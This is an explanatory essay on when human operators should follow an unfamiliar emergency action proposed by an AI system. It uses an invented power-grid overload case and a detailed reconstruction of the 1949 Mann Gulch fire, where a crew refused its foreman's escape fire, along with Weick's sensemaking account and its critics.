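# When operators should follow an unfamiliar emergency action proposed by an AI system

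## What makes an emergency proposal hard to judge?

People in an emergency often have to decide whether to take an action that someone or something else has proposed. The operator is the person or crew with authority to carry out the action or refuse it. The proposer is whoever or whatever suggests it, such as a foreman, a cockpit warning system or, more recently, an AI system. Most proposals are easy to judge because the operator has practised the action and understands its purpose. The hard ones look wrong and leave no time for checking, and people can die whether the operator refuses a sound proposal or follows a mistaken one. At Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949, a foreman tried to save his firefighters by lighting an escape fire, which burns off the fuel so that people can shelter on the burned ground. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) recounts how they ran past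 it and thirteen men died.

Suppose a winter storm has brought down two of the high-voltage lines that supply a city. One of the remaining lines is carrying far more current than its rating allows, and a protective relay will disconnect it in about sixty seconds. The control room's drill is to cut off 90,000 homes to reduce the load, then restore them in turns over the next few hours. An AI system instead proposes disconnecting another line, a healthy one that is bringing power towards the city, by opening its breakers. Nobody on the shift has ever disconnected a healthy line when others were already down. The display shows two breaker numbers, a confidence figure of 94 percent, and buttons to accept or reject the proposal.

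The AI system's recommendation to open the healthy line could be excellent or disastrous, depending on the state of the northern route. The healthy line feeds the substation where the overloaded line begins, so opening it would send the power along the northern route, which is longer but has spare capacity. That would clear the overload without cutting power to any home. But suppose a maintenance crew took a section of the northern route out of service that afternoon, and nobody updated the database that the AI system uses. Opening the healthy line would then black out the whole city.

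### Unfamiliar, unexplained, impossible to verify in time

The shift faces an unfamiliar action, meaning one that the operator has not practised and whose purpose is not apparent from the operator's view of the situation. The same action might be ordinary in another control room. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written with the Dutch grid operator TenneT, lists reconfiguring the grid's connections to relieve an overload ("topological remediation") among the measures that TenneT's operators already use. The familiar option is what the operator would do without the proposal. In the invented case, that means cutting off the 90,000 homes.

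The recommendation is also unexplained, since the display gives no reason for it, and the shift cannot verify it in a minute. Verifying a proposed action means checking before acting that it will work, without relying on the proposer's word. Each of these properties can occur without the others, though a word like "opaque" makes them easy to confuse.

A line on the display stating that the northern route has room would explain the recommendation but not verify it. An AI system working from the outdated database would display the same line, even though it was false. If an independent simulation using live measurements showed that the switching cleared the overload, the shift would know that it works without knowing why. A crew that had rehearsed the manoeuvre ten times would find it familiar but still could not tell whether the northern route was intact that night.

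Designers of grid software work on explanation and verification separately. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Grid-Agent that tests a proposed remedy in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the real grid, before accepting it. Another system in the survey, DrAgent, lays out its fault analysis step by step so that operators can inspect the diagnosis. A sandbox test can't verify a remedy if the sandbox relies on the same outdated database as the recommendation, because the test would repeat the error.

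Computing time may be a smaller obstacle than confirming the state of the grid. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory, warns in *Generative artificial intelligence for the power grid* that detailed simulations across thousands of scenarios can take prohibitively long. NLR is developing faster approximate models but keeps full simulation and human review as part of validation. Simulating a single switching action looks more feasible. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a set of NLR slides, gives a figure of 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes for automated outage studies, or under two seconds each. A telephone call to check whether the northern route is in service would probably take longer than sixty seconds.

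### Four outcomes and two errors

A proposal can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or refuse it. The outcomes of these four combinations in the invented control room are as follows.

| | The shift follows | The shift refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal is right | The overload clears and nobody loses power | Wrongful refusal: 90,000 homes lose power needlessly |
| The proposal is wrong | Wrongful compliance: the whole city goes dark | 90,000 homes lose power, and the rest of the city keeps it |

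Wrongful refusal means refusing an action that would have worked, and wrongful compliance means following one that does harm. Both terms describe outcomes, so a careful crew with poor information can commit either. Refusing commits the operator to the familiar option, which does harm of its own. That harm was mild in the control room and fatal at Mann Gulch.

Following a bad proposal leaves more evidence than refusing a good one. If operators black out a city by following a proposal, an inquiry can trace the breakers they opened. When they wrongly refuse one, power returns to the homes within hours and the standard procedure appears to have worked, so nobody learns that the outage was avoidable unless somebody reruns the night in a simulator. An organisation that counts only visible failures will therefore tend to underestimate the harm of refusing.

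### Why a good proposal and a faulty one look alike

Operators need a workable account of what is happening before they can decide anything. Forming that account is called sensemaking. *Organizing and the process of sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) defines it as turning circumstances into a situation that people comprehend explicitly in words and that "serves as a springboard into action". Weick had earlier distinguished it from decision making, which begins with clear questions and tries to remove ignorance, whereas sensemaking begins with vague questions and tries to reduce confusion. *Data-Frame Theory*, on Gary Klein's website, describes sensemaking as fitting data into an explanatory structure, or frame, while also fitting the frame around the data. On the winter night, the shift's frame is "we have too few lines", and a recommendation to give up another line does not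 fit that frame.

Klein, a research psychologist, developed the best-known account of how experts act under time pressure, the recognition-primed decision model. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, with 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents. At over 80 percent of 156 decision points, the commanders had recognised the situation as a familiar type and already knew a course of action for it. The researchers, who had expected to hear about hard choices, found any sign that a commander had compared options side by side at fewer than 12 percent of the decision points.

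Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, describes three levels of the model. At the simplest, the expert matches the situation to a type and acts. When events violate what the expert expected from that type, the expert looks for another explanation that fits the evidence. When the expert doubts the action, they imagine carrying it out, then adopt it if it works, modify it if it nearly works, and otherwise consider the next one. The expert stops at the first workable action, which need not be the best one.

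One rescue in the 1988 study illustrates the last of these levels. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The commander imagined fitting the standard harness, but rejected it because turning her round to fasten it would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second type of strap for similar reasons and settled on a ladder belt, which buckles from behind. This took him less than a minute. But ladder belts are made to fit sturdy firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman slipped through hers into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he should have used a plain rope, so a proposer who suggested it would have helped.

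The study is limited because it relies on commanders' memories, some of them more than five years old, and because the researchers did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. A more important limit for AI advice is that Klein and colleagues found no case in which a commander chose among options that came from outside. The model describes people who generate their own actions, so we can only infer how they would treat an action proposed by someone else.

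If operators put an outside proposal through the same tests, an unfamiliar action will by definition fail to match their experience. Imagining how it would play out does not help, because they rely on the same assumptions that made it look strange. The shift expects that opening the healthy line would make the last lines fail and black out the city. The operators would expect this whether the northern route is open or closed, so they would reject the proposal whether it is good or bad. The confidence figure does not help them either if the AI system calculates it from the outdated database, because it comes to 94 percent in both cases.

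A strange proposal is evidence that either the proposer or the operator is wrong about the situation, but it doesn't show which. Experts have good reason to take strangeness seriously. In another incident from the 1988 study, a firefighter led his men into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire. The water had too little effect, and the house grew very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he could tell from the mismatch that he had misread the fire, and he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. An AI system's odd recommendation might likewise mean that the operator has misread the situation, or it might come from a stale record. Klein reviewed 25 poor decisions and found that some people had all the information they needed but explained each clue away. An operator can easily do the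 same by assuming that the computer has glitched, though sometimes that assumption is correct.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough regard to contrary evidence, makes wrongful compliance more likely. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even where it is better than one's own judgement, makes wrongful refusal more likely. A single error does not prove either tendency, since an unbiased operator will also sometimes guess wrong.

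Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that this requires an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. An operator who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will usually be right, but is only complying. The standard is hard to meet in a control room, where the shift cannot tell the difference in a minute. Unless someone has already prepared a way to check the advice, the shift may only be able to accept all of it or refuse all of it.

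In 20 of the 22 studies behind these terms, the participants were novices, and in 20 they formed their own judgment before seeing the advice and could then revise it. This literature therefore offers little evidence about how strongly either tendency affects trained operators with a minute to act.

### Alarms, recommendations and automatic actions

An alarm signals a condition, and the operator must work out the response. A recommendation gives a response that the operator can accept or refuse. An automatic action happens without the operator's approval, as the relay's will in the invented case, and the operator can at most interrupt or reverse it. Automatic action need not involve AI. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) use "AI" only for systems that learn patterns from data, and they class a device that performs chest compressions by a fixed procedure as automation.

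Recommending an action, rather than only raising an alarm, can make a considerable difference. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a simulation in which only 42 percent of participants took the protective step within 20 minutes of a generic flood alert. In a study with 52 people, those who received specific recommendations from Lim's AI system reported a lower mental workload than those who received generic alerts (41.2 against 58.7 on a standard questionnaire). A lower workload is welcome in an emergency, but when a recommendation is easy to understand, operators can easily follow it even if it is wrong.

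In practice, there can be little difference between a system that recommends actions and one that takes them automatically. Kroposki's slides show an alarm tool that gives the grid operator a series of yes/no prompts, such as whether to readjust generation when the grid's frequency is falling. The same slides describe floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The tool should spare operators from answering each alarm, but an operator who presses "yes" at anything near that pace exercises little judgement over the resulting actions.

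### Where AI systems advise in emergencies now

Power grids offer the clearest example of AI advice already in use. TenneT has deployed a tool called GridOptions, which recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines. Koster describes the communication as one-way, with the tool supplying context and recommendations and the human operator deciding. Other grid tools do not propose emergency actions. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, has a tool available for testing that ranks and summarises control-room alarms (EPRI, 2026). GridCompanion, an assistant that the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented in April 2026, helps control-room staff with their analyses without intervening in the grid (VDE, 2026). California's grid operator chose a less urgent task for its language-model pilot, the handling of planned maintenance requests (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan,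 *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*).

Utilities use AI to set maintenance priorities and forecast demand. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert Wilden quotes says few utilities could trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, which steps it had taken and why. That would make it harder to investigate cases where an operator wrongly followed an AI system's advice. It would also keep operators from building up the record of past advice that might justify following the next unfamiliar recommendation.

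Outside the grid, Lim's disaster system has reached a municipal pilot. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 US clinicians about ambulance work and found that the use of AI there "remains limited". The clinicians worried about reliability, legal exposure and their professional autonomy.

Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to assist grid operators in real time. Kroposki goes beyond assistance and lists automation, "especially in emergency condition", among the functions of a future control room.

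## What happened when a fire crew refused its foreman's escape fire in 1949?

At Mann Gulch on 5 August 1949, the unfamiliar emergency action came from a foreman, R. Wagner Dodge, rather than a machine. The fifteen men with him were in the position of the operators. Fourteen were smokejumpers, who parachute to remote fires, and the other was James Harrison, a fire guard from a nearby campground. None of the fifteen sheltered in Dodge's escape fire, and only two lived.

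*Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) gives the most careful reconstruction of the last twenty minutes. Rothermel, who studied fire behaviour at the US Forest Service's laboratory in Missoula, did the work at the request of Norman Maclean, who was writing the book *Young Men and Fire*. He calculated how fast the fire would have spread through each kind of vegetation, then fitted the results to the survivors' accounts and to distances that Maclean and a former smokejumper had measured in the gulch. Rothermel warns that the late events look precise but "cannot be verified", so the clock times are approximate.

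### From the turnaround to the escape fire

Mann Gulch runs down to the Missouri River about 20 miles north of Helena. The fire began on the ridge along its south side. When the smokejumpers landed near the head of the gulch at about four o'clock, the fire covered about 60 acres and nobody was worried about it. Their only radio broke in the drop. Dodge judged the front of the fire too dangerous to attack, so he sent the crew along the north slope towards the river, where they could fight the fire from upwind.

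By about 5:30, burning debris had started new fires near the mouth of the gulch, between the crew and the river. Dodge caught up with his men at about 5:40 and led them on into a strong headwind. At about 5:45 he saw fire 150 to 200 yards ahead on their side of the gulch, so he turned them around and led them diagonally back up the gulch, with the ridge above them on the left.

At about 5:53 p.m. the foreman told his crew to throw away everything heavy. Two minutes later they came out of the trees into open grass, where he stopped and lit the escape fire. The watch of James Harrison, one of the men killed by the main fire, stopped at 5:56.

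The table compares Rothermel's estimates for the fire with those for the crew. One hundred feet a minute is a little over one mile an hour.

| Stretch | Distance | Fire, feet a minute | Crew, feet a minute | Crew's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fires to the turnaround (5:45) | 400 yards | 120 | Walking towards the fire | 4 to 6 minutes |
| Turnaround to dropped tools (5:53) | 450 yards | 170 to 280 | 170 | About 1 minute |
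| Dropped tools to escape fire (5:55) | 240 yards | 360 to 610 | 360 | About 30 seconds |
| Beyond the escape fire (5:56) | 100 yards, for the slowest men | 600 to 750 | 400 | None |

The men moved faster on every stretch, but the fire gained speed more quickly than they did. The trees thinned as the men climbed, so the fire was exposed to more wind and burned dry grass instead of timber litter. The uphill grade slowed the men and sped up the fire. Dodge had chosen this direction partly to reach lighter fuel, away from the heavy timber across the gulch. Rothermel points out that the move increased the danger, because fire travels fastest in light fuel.

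### What the men could see and hear

Seven weeks later the three survivors testified to a U.S. Forest Service inquiry. The transcript, *Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire* (1949), is the best evidence for the seconds in which the men decided what to do, but the three accounts differ.

Dodge said he stopped the crew and explained to at least eight men that they would have to burn off some of the light fuel and get inside the burned area. He lit a clump of bunch grass and tried to light another. When he looked up, an area "100 feet square" was ablaze. He told the nearest men to wait a few seconds for the middle to burn out, then cross through the flames with him. He put their chances inside at "more than even". He also told them to get out matches and light more grass, but nobody did. Someone said, "To hell with this, I am getting out of here!" and the men went past him while he shouted.

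The other two survivors, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, heard much less. The only words Sallee could recall from Dodge were "Up this way". He took Dodge to mean that they should run up alongside the new fire, which might slow the main one, and he did so. He didn't realise that Dodge had wanted them inside it until he looked back from the top of the ridge. Rumsey heard no instruction over the "terrible roar" of the main fire, although he did hear somebody say "To hell with that". He remembered thinking that Dodge's fire was a good idea, though he wasn't sure what it was for, but he couldn't stop thinking about the ridge.

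The ridge was the familiar option. Sallee said trainers had always told the crew that a fire slows or stops at the top of a ridge. The men had been climbing without knowing how far away the ridge was, and it came into view at about the point where Dodge stopped. Sallee guessed it was 200 yards off. Maclean later put the distance to the rimrock, a wall of rock just below the crest, at 100 to 140 yards.

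The men could see a goal that matched their training, but their foreman, Dodge, wanted them to stop short of it and walk into the flames of his escape fire. Sallee remembered those flames as one to three feet high, while Rumsey said they were waist or shoulder high. The main fire was about 50 yards behind Dodge, with flames up to 40 feet high. Rothermel estimates that nobody paused for more than 15 seconds.

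Some men may have had no pause at all. Dodge thought the end of the line was about 150 feet behind him when he lit the grass, and the main fire was about the same distance away. Both figures are rough, but they put the last man almost level with the flames. He would have come out of the trees to find a second fire burning and other men already running past it.

The witnesses disagreed about who was there to hear the order. Sallee thought only he, Rumsey and Eldon Diettert were close to Dodge. Dodge said William Hellman, his second in command, was at the front with him, but Sallee was positive that Hellman was near the back. Dodge knew only three of the crew by name.

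Dodge also contradicted himself about whether the men had understood. He told the Board that he doubted they knew how a burned area could help them survive, and a moment later that they "couldn't help but understand". The second remark may refer only to his words, which he believed the men had heard. He argued that Sallee and Rumsey had heard him from 250 to 300 yards away, so men 50 yards away must have heard him too. But Sallee testified that from the top of the ridge he could hear Dodge shouting but couldn't make out what he said.

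### Why burned ground protects

A fire can spread only where there is fuel, so it goes around a patch that has already burned. The patch has to be large enough to keep the people inside it away from the flames and their radiant heat. They also need air they can breathe. Rothermel puts the temperature of the flames at 1,500 to 1,800 degrees Fahrenheit, and heat that intense kills mainly by damaging the airways and lungs.

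Dodge lay on his side in the ashes with a wet handkerchief over his mouth and nose and his face close to the ground. In a statement that the news site Wildfire Today reproduces, he described three gusts of hot air that almost lifted him as the fire passed over. He stood up at 6:10 with no burns or scorched clothing.

Whether an escape fire works depends on the fuel. Dry grass burns out quickly and leaves little to smoulder, so people can enter the burned ground almost at once, whereas timber keeps burning. In the Butte fire of 1985, which burned in continuous forest, crews had to stay under reflective shelters for one to two hours, even in large clearings prepared beforehand. The open grass at Mann Gulch made the main fire too fast to outrun, but it also burned off quickly enough for Dodge to use the method.

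According to Sallee, Dodge's fire went straight up the slope towards the ridge, even though a strong wind was blowing up the gulch and should have carried the fire with it. Rothermel suggests that the column of hot air rising from the main fire was directly overhead and briefly blocked the wind. That would also explain how Dodge lit the grass with book matches, which work poorly in wind. If Rothermel is right, even a fire expert standing beside Dodge would probably have predicted the wrong path for the escape fire.

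Dodge had never lit an escape fire before and could not recall being taught about them. He said it "just seemed the logical thing to do", since he had been trained to get into a burned area if he could. Fred Stillings, who ran the smokejumper programme, said the men learned to cut back into ground the main fire had already burned, or to go round the fire's flank. He knew of no case of anyone using an escape fire. Another Forest Service officer, Clayton Crocker, knew of none in the region and said the method was seldom possible outside grassland. The usual advice would have failed here, because reaching the burned ground behind the main fire meant, by Dodge's estimate, crossing 250 to 300 feet of almost solid flame.

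People who knew grass fires were already somewhat familiar with the idea. Henry Thol, who had worked for the Forest Service for thirty years and whose son died in the gulch, criticised Dodge harshly before the Board. But he took it for granted that a crew could burn off a patch and shelter there if it acted early enough.

Escape fires have since become an accepted last resort. The Wildland Firefighter Foundation's 2023 *Incident Summary Page for the 100 Fires Project* calls them potentially viable in fine fuels such as grass. They can still fail. The 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots who died on the Yarnell Hill fire had attempted one, according to Wildfire Today.

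### Would obedience have saved everyone?

The Board of Review found, in a report Weick quotes, that the men would have been saved if they had heeded Dodge and gone into the burned area with him. Many people have since drawn the same lesson, that the foreman was right and the crew died because they didn't listen.

The evidence supports the Board's conclusion for the men closest to Dodge. Dodge survived without a burn. He then found Joseph Sylvia, who was fatally burned, only about 200 feet away by his own estimate. Sallee told the Board he believed the crew would have survived inside the escape fire. Rumsey said that he and Sallee "chastised ourselves for being so stupid" as they waited for the fire to pass.

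It is less clear that the burned ground could have protected sixteen men as well as it protected one. Rothermel calls it "a large area". Alexander, Ackerman and Baxter later estimated, in *An analysis of Dodge's escape fire on the 1949 Mann Gulch Fire* (2009), that it covered only 0.2 acres when the main fire arrived, with flames about 10 feet high sweeping round it. Wildfire Today gives their dimensions as about 120 by 86 feet. That is close to Dodge's "100 feet square", but hard to reconcile with the accounts of Sallee and Rumsey, who remembered climbing beside his fire for much of the way to the ridge.

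Even by the smaller estimate, the burned area had more than 500 square feet for each man, so all sixteen could have lain down. They would have needed to stay near the middle, and even there the nearest unburned grass would have been not much more than 40 feet away. Dodge survived there, but men nearer the edge might have been hurt. Their chances were surely still better than in the open grass on the slope below the rimrock, where nobody survived.

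A bigger problem for the Board's finding is that four of the dead may never have heard the order. Searchers found their bodies 375 yards beyond the escape fire, much further than the others. To get that far from Dodge's position before the fire caught them, they would have had to run uphill through heat and smoke at 562 feet a minute, or about six and a half miles an hour, which Rothermel considers all but impossible. Even if they had gone ahead of the group when the crew dropped its tools, they would have needed to run 462 feet a minute, still an extraordinary pace on that slope. He concludes that they were probably not with Dodge. This fits Sallee's recollection that one man, David Navon, was up the slope ahead of the crew.

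Dodge, however, testified that he was at the head of the line and that everyone had to pass him. Rothermel also weakens his own argument from speed by allowing that men may have kept running for some time after the fire first reached them, with patches of it burning around them. In that case, the four could have started beside Dodge and run more slowly. But if they had already gone ahead of Dodge, obeying his order could have saved at most nine of the thirteen who died.

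Four of the men who refused went up towards the ridge beside Dodge's fire, and two of them lived. Sallee and Rumsey climbed along the right-hand edge of his fire, went through a crevice in the 6-to-12-foot-high rimrock, and took refuge among loose rocks on the far side. Diettert reached the same wall but went round it to the right and died there. Hellman went up the left side of the fire and crossed the ridge badly burned. The other eleven went on up the gulch or across the slope, and none of them survived. The US National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) records that five men were still alive after the wildfire had passed, but Hellman and Sylvia died the next day.

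Sallee and Rumsey therefore survived without obeying the foreman, and a fast runner who took the shortest way up to the ridge had some chance of living. Lying in the ashes of the escape fire was still much safer. Rumsey was so exhausted at the top that he collapsed in a juniper bush, and Sallee had to get him moving again.

The Board also asked whether Dodge could have lit his fire sooner. Its chairman, C. M. Granger, had walked the ground and noticed similar grass in a fairly open place near the turnaround. Dodge replied that he had not thought it necessary at that point, and that heavy timber across the narrow gulch would have made the place very hot if it caught fire. The crew had at least four minutes there by Rothermel's figures, which would have been enough time to explain what a burned patch was for and let the men watch it burn out before they had to enter it.

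Thol made a broader version of this argument. He said that Dodge should have taken the crew over the ridge when he rejoined them, or burned off a patch while there was still plenty of time. Instead he had led them down a gulch whose lower end he could not see. Thol said that by the time Dodge lit the grass, the crew had realised that going there was a mistake "and did not want to make another". As a grieving father, Thol was not neutral, and he was judging with hindsight, but his point about timing is sound. The Board's finding covers only the last half-minute, when the crew had few choices left.

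### Did the escape fire trap anyone?

Thol also accused Dodge of causing some of the deaths. He said the escape fire had caught men above it and cut off those below it from the ridge. As evidence, he cited the positions of the bodies, such as Stanley Reba's, which lay about 200 yards below where Dodge had lit the grass. Granger answered that men might have rolled or slid downhill after the fire hit them.

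The Forest Service's investigators had taken the possibility seriously. G. A. Gustafson, its chief of fire control, told the Board that the effect of the escape fire on the men's chances "was one of the things that bothered me". Rothermel lists whether the escape fire overtook the crew among the unresolved questions.

Sallee and Rumsey both said that the escape fire had not hindered them. Their accounts are weak evidence about the other men, because the two left Dodge early and passed on the side away from the main fire, and Granger acknowledged that they were speaking only for themselves. The direction the escape fire spread is better evidence in Dodge's favour. If it burned straight up the slope, it did not burn toward the men who kept going along the gulch, as most of the dead had done.

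The escape fire would, however, have blocked anyone who came up from behind and wanted to climb to the ridge. He could take the longer route, passing below it before climbing, or go up its left side with the main fire closing in. Hellman took the left side, and the flames caught him near the top. Perhaps he would have died anyway, since he was already close to the main fire, but the charge is plausible in his case at least. At the 75th anniversary in 2024, Evergreen Magazine's *Mann Gulch* still described the question as a mystery.

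The dispute matters for more than blame because Dodge lit the escape fire without waiting for his crew to agree to the plan. The men who refused then had a new fire to get past, so the familiar choice, running, was no longer quite the same option it would have been if he had done nothing.

### How far to trust the record

The end of Rothermel's timetable depends on Harrison's watch, which is weak evidence. Drawing on Maclean's research, Weick reports that A. J. Cramer, a member of the inquiry team, kept seven or eight of the victims' watches. The Forest Service released only Harrison's. Another had stopped at 5:42, earlier than Rothermel's time for the turnaround.

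In 1951 Cramer persuaded Sallee, Rumsey and the district ranger, Robert Jansson, to change their testimony about when key events happened. Jansson had been near the river when the fire blew up, and his original account pointed to a time closer to 5:30 than to 6:00. Weick says nobody knows why the Forest Service tried so hard to establish the later time. Parents of the dead sued it for sending the crew in, so it had a stake in what the evidence showed.

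The 1949 transcript predates those changes, but its times also conflict with the watches. Sallee told the Board that Dodge lit the grass at about 6:05. Dodge said that the main fire took about five minutes to pass over him and that his own watch then read 6:10, which puts the lighting at nearly the time Sallee gave. Rothermel, relying on Harrison's watch, estimated that Dodge lay in the ashes for about 14 minutes.

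The inquiry had its own weaknesses. Every member of the Board worked for the Forest Service, and the Board dated its report 29 September, one day after the main hearings were due to end. Before the Board heard any witnesses, Granger said the two main points to settle were whether Dodge should have foreseen the danger and whether he had done enough to make the men follow him. He did not include whether the men had good reason to refuse.

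Sallee and Rumsey's memories are also a problem. Maclean took the two men back to the gulch in 1978 and compared what they said with physical traces, such as the cross that marked where Dodge lit his fire. He found that they remembered events after they got through the rimrock more accurately than earlier events, which included the seconds beside Dodge's fire.

An error in the recorded times would affect some of Rothermel's results more than others. The crew covered 690 yards between the turnaround and the escape fire. If that took twenty minutes instead of ten, they were walking at little more than a mile an hour and were not in a desperate race for most of the way. The final gap does not depend on those times, because Dodge and Sallee both put the main fire about 50 yards away when Dodge lit the grass. At Rothermel's speeds, the fire would have covered that distance in under 30 seconds.

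Part of Sallee's testimony conflicts even with this. He said that when he crossed the ridge and looked back, the main fire had only just reached the bottom of Dodge's fire, which other men were still passing. On Rothermel's timing, Sallee would have had to climb at least 100 yards of very steep slope in about half a minute, faster than the pace Rothermel thought nearly impossible on a gentler slope. Either Sallee misremembered, or the main fire slowed before it reached Dodge. If it slowed, the men at the back may have had a minute or more to see their foreman standing unharmed inside his own fire.

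## Why did the order make no sense to the crew?

The Board of Review concluded that the men would have lived if they had heeded Dodge, but it paid little attention to why they hadn't. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist at the University of Michigan, offered the best-known explanation in 1993. He argued that the crew lost both its understanding of the fire and the small organisation that gave the foreman's orders authority, and that each loss made the other worse. By the time Dodge called his men into the burned grass, they could not make sense of the order and no longer had a reason to follow one they didn't understand.

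### How the crew came apart

The spotters on the aircraft expected a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can surround and isolate by ten o'clock the next morning. Weick argues the men kept this expectation for too long. They grew uneasy about the fire, but they could see Dodge and Harrison eating supper and David Navon taking photographs, which suggested it couldn't be very serious.

The crew was walking towards the river, where it would be safe, when Dodge turned the men round and led them at an angle up the slope. By Weick's account, only Dodge had seen the fire ahead, so the others could see no reason for the change. He then told them to throw away their gear, and finally lit a new fire across what looked like the only way out.

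Confused people can often recover by comparing what they know, but these men were spread out in smoke and deafening noise, and each saw something different or nothing. They were nearly strangers and had hardly talked all afternoon.

Weick thinks the crew's organisation had too little structure to make up for this. The foreman led the line, chose the route and gave the orders. His second in command walked at the rear, repeated the orders and checked that the men had understood them. The rest cleared a strip around the fire, each working on his own stretch, so they could do the job well without knowing one another.

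According to Weick, this arrangement first broke down when Dodge stayed behind with Harrison and left William Hellman to lead. The men spread out, Navon tried to take over, and nobody at the back was repeating orders. Hellman was used to passing on decisions, not planning escapes. The order to drop tools then did more serious damage. A firefighter running from a fire without his tools may wonder whether he is still a firefighter, and Weick thinks the men now saw themselves as individuals in danger. They were no longer a crew, so Dodge was effectively no longer their foreman.

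Weick calls such a collapse a cosmology episode, in which people suddenly stop feeling that the world is orderly and makes sense, and at the same time lose the means of working out what is happening. Someone who is merely surprised can ask a colleague what is going on, but on the slope the nearest colleague was a stranger who was just as lost.

Weick then borrows Freud's claim about military units that panic results from a group's disintegration rather than causing it. He thinks the three survivors were better able to control their fear because Sallee and Rumsey stayed together and Dodge kept thinking about a crew he assumed still existed. This evidence is weak. Sallee roused Rumsey at the top of the ridge, but by then both had run past the escape fire. Diettert had set out beside them and died after taking another way round the rock, so the crevice may have done more to save the pair than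 staying together did.

### What a sturdier crew might have done in the last minute

Weick proposes four sources of resilience for groups in this position. He discusses them mostly in general terms, so readers have to work out what each would have changed for the crew beside Dodge's fire.

One is improvisation, or making do with whatever is to hand. The Forest Service had four guidelines for fire emergencies at the time: start a backfire if possible, get to a ridge top where the fuel is thinner, turn into the fire and try to work through it, and don't let the fire pick the spot where it hits you. Weick suggests that Dodge's fire satisfied all four, though he admits this is a bit of a stretch. Men who were used to adapting such guidelines might have recognised the burned grass as a way of working through the main fire, or they might have thought of another way out. But heading for the ridge,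 as the men did, was also one of the guidelines.

A crew can also withstand the loss of its structure if each man keeps everyone's role in mind, which Weick calls a virtual role system. A man who came out of the trees too late to hear Dodge could have put himself in the foreman's place and asked what a second fire might be for. This would have helped only if he knew that burned ground gives protection, or could work it out in a few seconds.

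The attitude of wisdom, which Weick takes from the psychologist John Meacham, means holding beliefs "without excessive confidence or excessive cautiousness". A man with this attitude would have doubted both his chances of reaching the ridge in time and the foreman who was setting fire to the grass in front of him. Doubt might have made him consider the escape fire more carefully, but he still would not have known which way to go, and the main fire was probably less than thirty seconds away.

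Respectful interaction would have made the most difference. Weick follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in describing it as a combination of trust, honesty and self-respect. People trust others' reports enough to act on them, report honestly themselves, and don't discard their own perceptions. Weick thinks that if a crew that interacts this way loses its formal structure, its members can still fall back on "trusting compliance" or on blindly copying someone else's solution. At Mann Gulch, a man near Dodge might have followed him into the ashes without knowing why, and the men behind could then have seen him do it, even if they couldn't hear anyone over the fire.

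### Where the account departs from the record

Weick took his facts from a single book, Norman Maclean's *Young Men and Fire*. He defends this choice by listing Maclean's evidence, including interviews with the survivors, physical traces, archives, visits to the gulch and models of fire spread. He then checks that evidence against a published list of fifteen threats to validity and finds that it deals well with twelve and is "moderately vulnerable" to the other three. This is a good reason to trust Maclean on where the men were and when, but it doesn't support claims about what the thirteen men who died felt, because nobody could interview them.

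Thomas Basbøll of Copenhagen Business School, the most persistent critic of Weick's paper, argues that Weick misread Maclean's book. In *Error and Blame, part 1*, Basbøll (2015) disputes Weick's claim that the crew held a "stubborn belief" in a 10:00 fire. Maclean reports that smokejumpers called every fire they jumped on a ten o'clock fire. The phrase also matched a Forest Service policy from the 1930s, so it expressed the crew's general attitude more than a judgement of this fire. Citing a passage from Maclean, Basbøll adds that after about an hour in the gulch the men gave up hope of finishing by morning.

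Basbøll is right about the deadline, but the passage he quotes is about how long the job would take. The men could have expected to work past ten without imagining that they might die before six. The timing is a bigger problem for Weick. Whatever the men believed at five o'clock, by 5:53 they were hurrying uphill with flames behind them and could no longer have thought the fire was routine. Believing that it was routine may help explain how they got into danger, but it can't explain why they refused the escape fire.

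The evidence for panic is also weak. Basbøll (2015) points out in *Error and Blame, part 4* that Maclean writes "the men did not panic". Dodge testified that "no stampeding was occurring" when he stopped the crew (reprinted in Introna, 2018, *On the Making of Sense in Sensemaking*), though he had an interest in presenting his crew as orderly. Weick uses panic to mean that people stop thinking, but Sallee had worked out that Dodge's fire might slow the main one, and he chose his route accordingly.

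The same testimony undermines what Weick writes about the tools. Dodge said he had told the men to drop "all heavy equipment" and learned only later that they had discarded their shovels and pulaskis (firefighters' axes with a digging blade). Holt and Cornelissen (2014), drawing on Maclean and Basbøll, add in *Sensemaking Revisited* that some men had dropped their tools well before the order. If so, Dodge's order did not strip those men of their identity as firefighters, and they may simply have wanted to run faster. Weick could answer that losing the tools mattered no matter who decided to drop them, but neither survivor's testimony about the final moments suggests that the loss troubled him.

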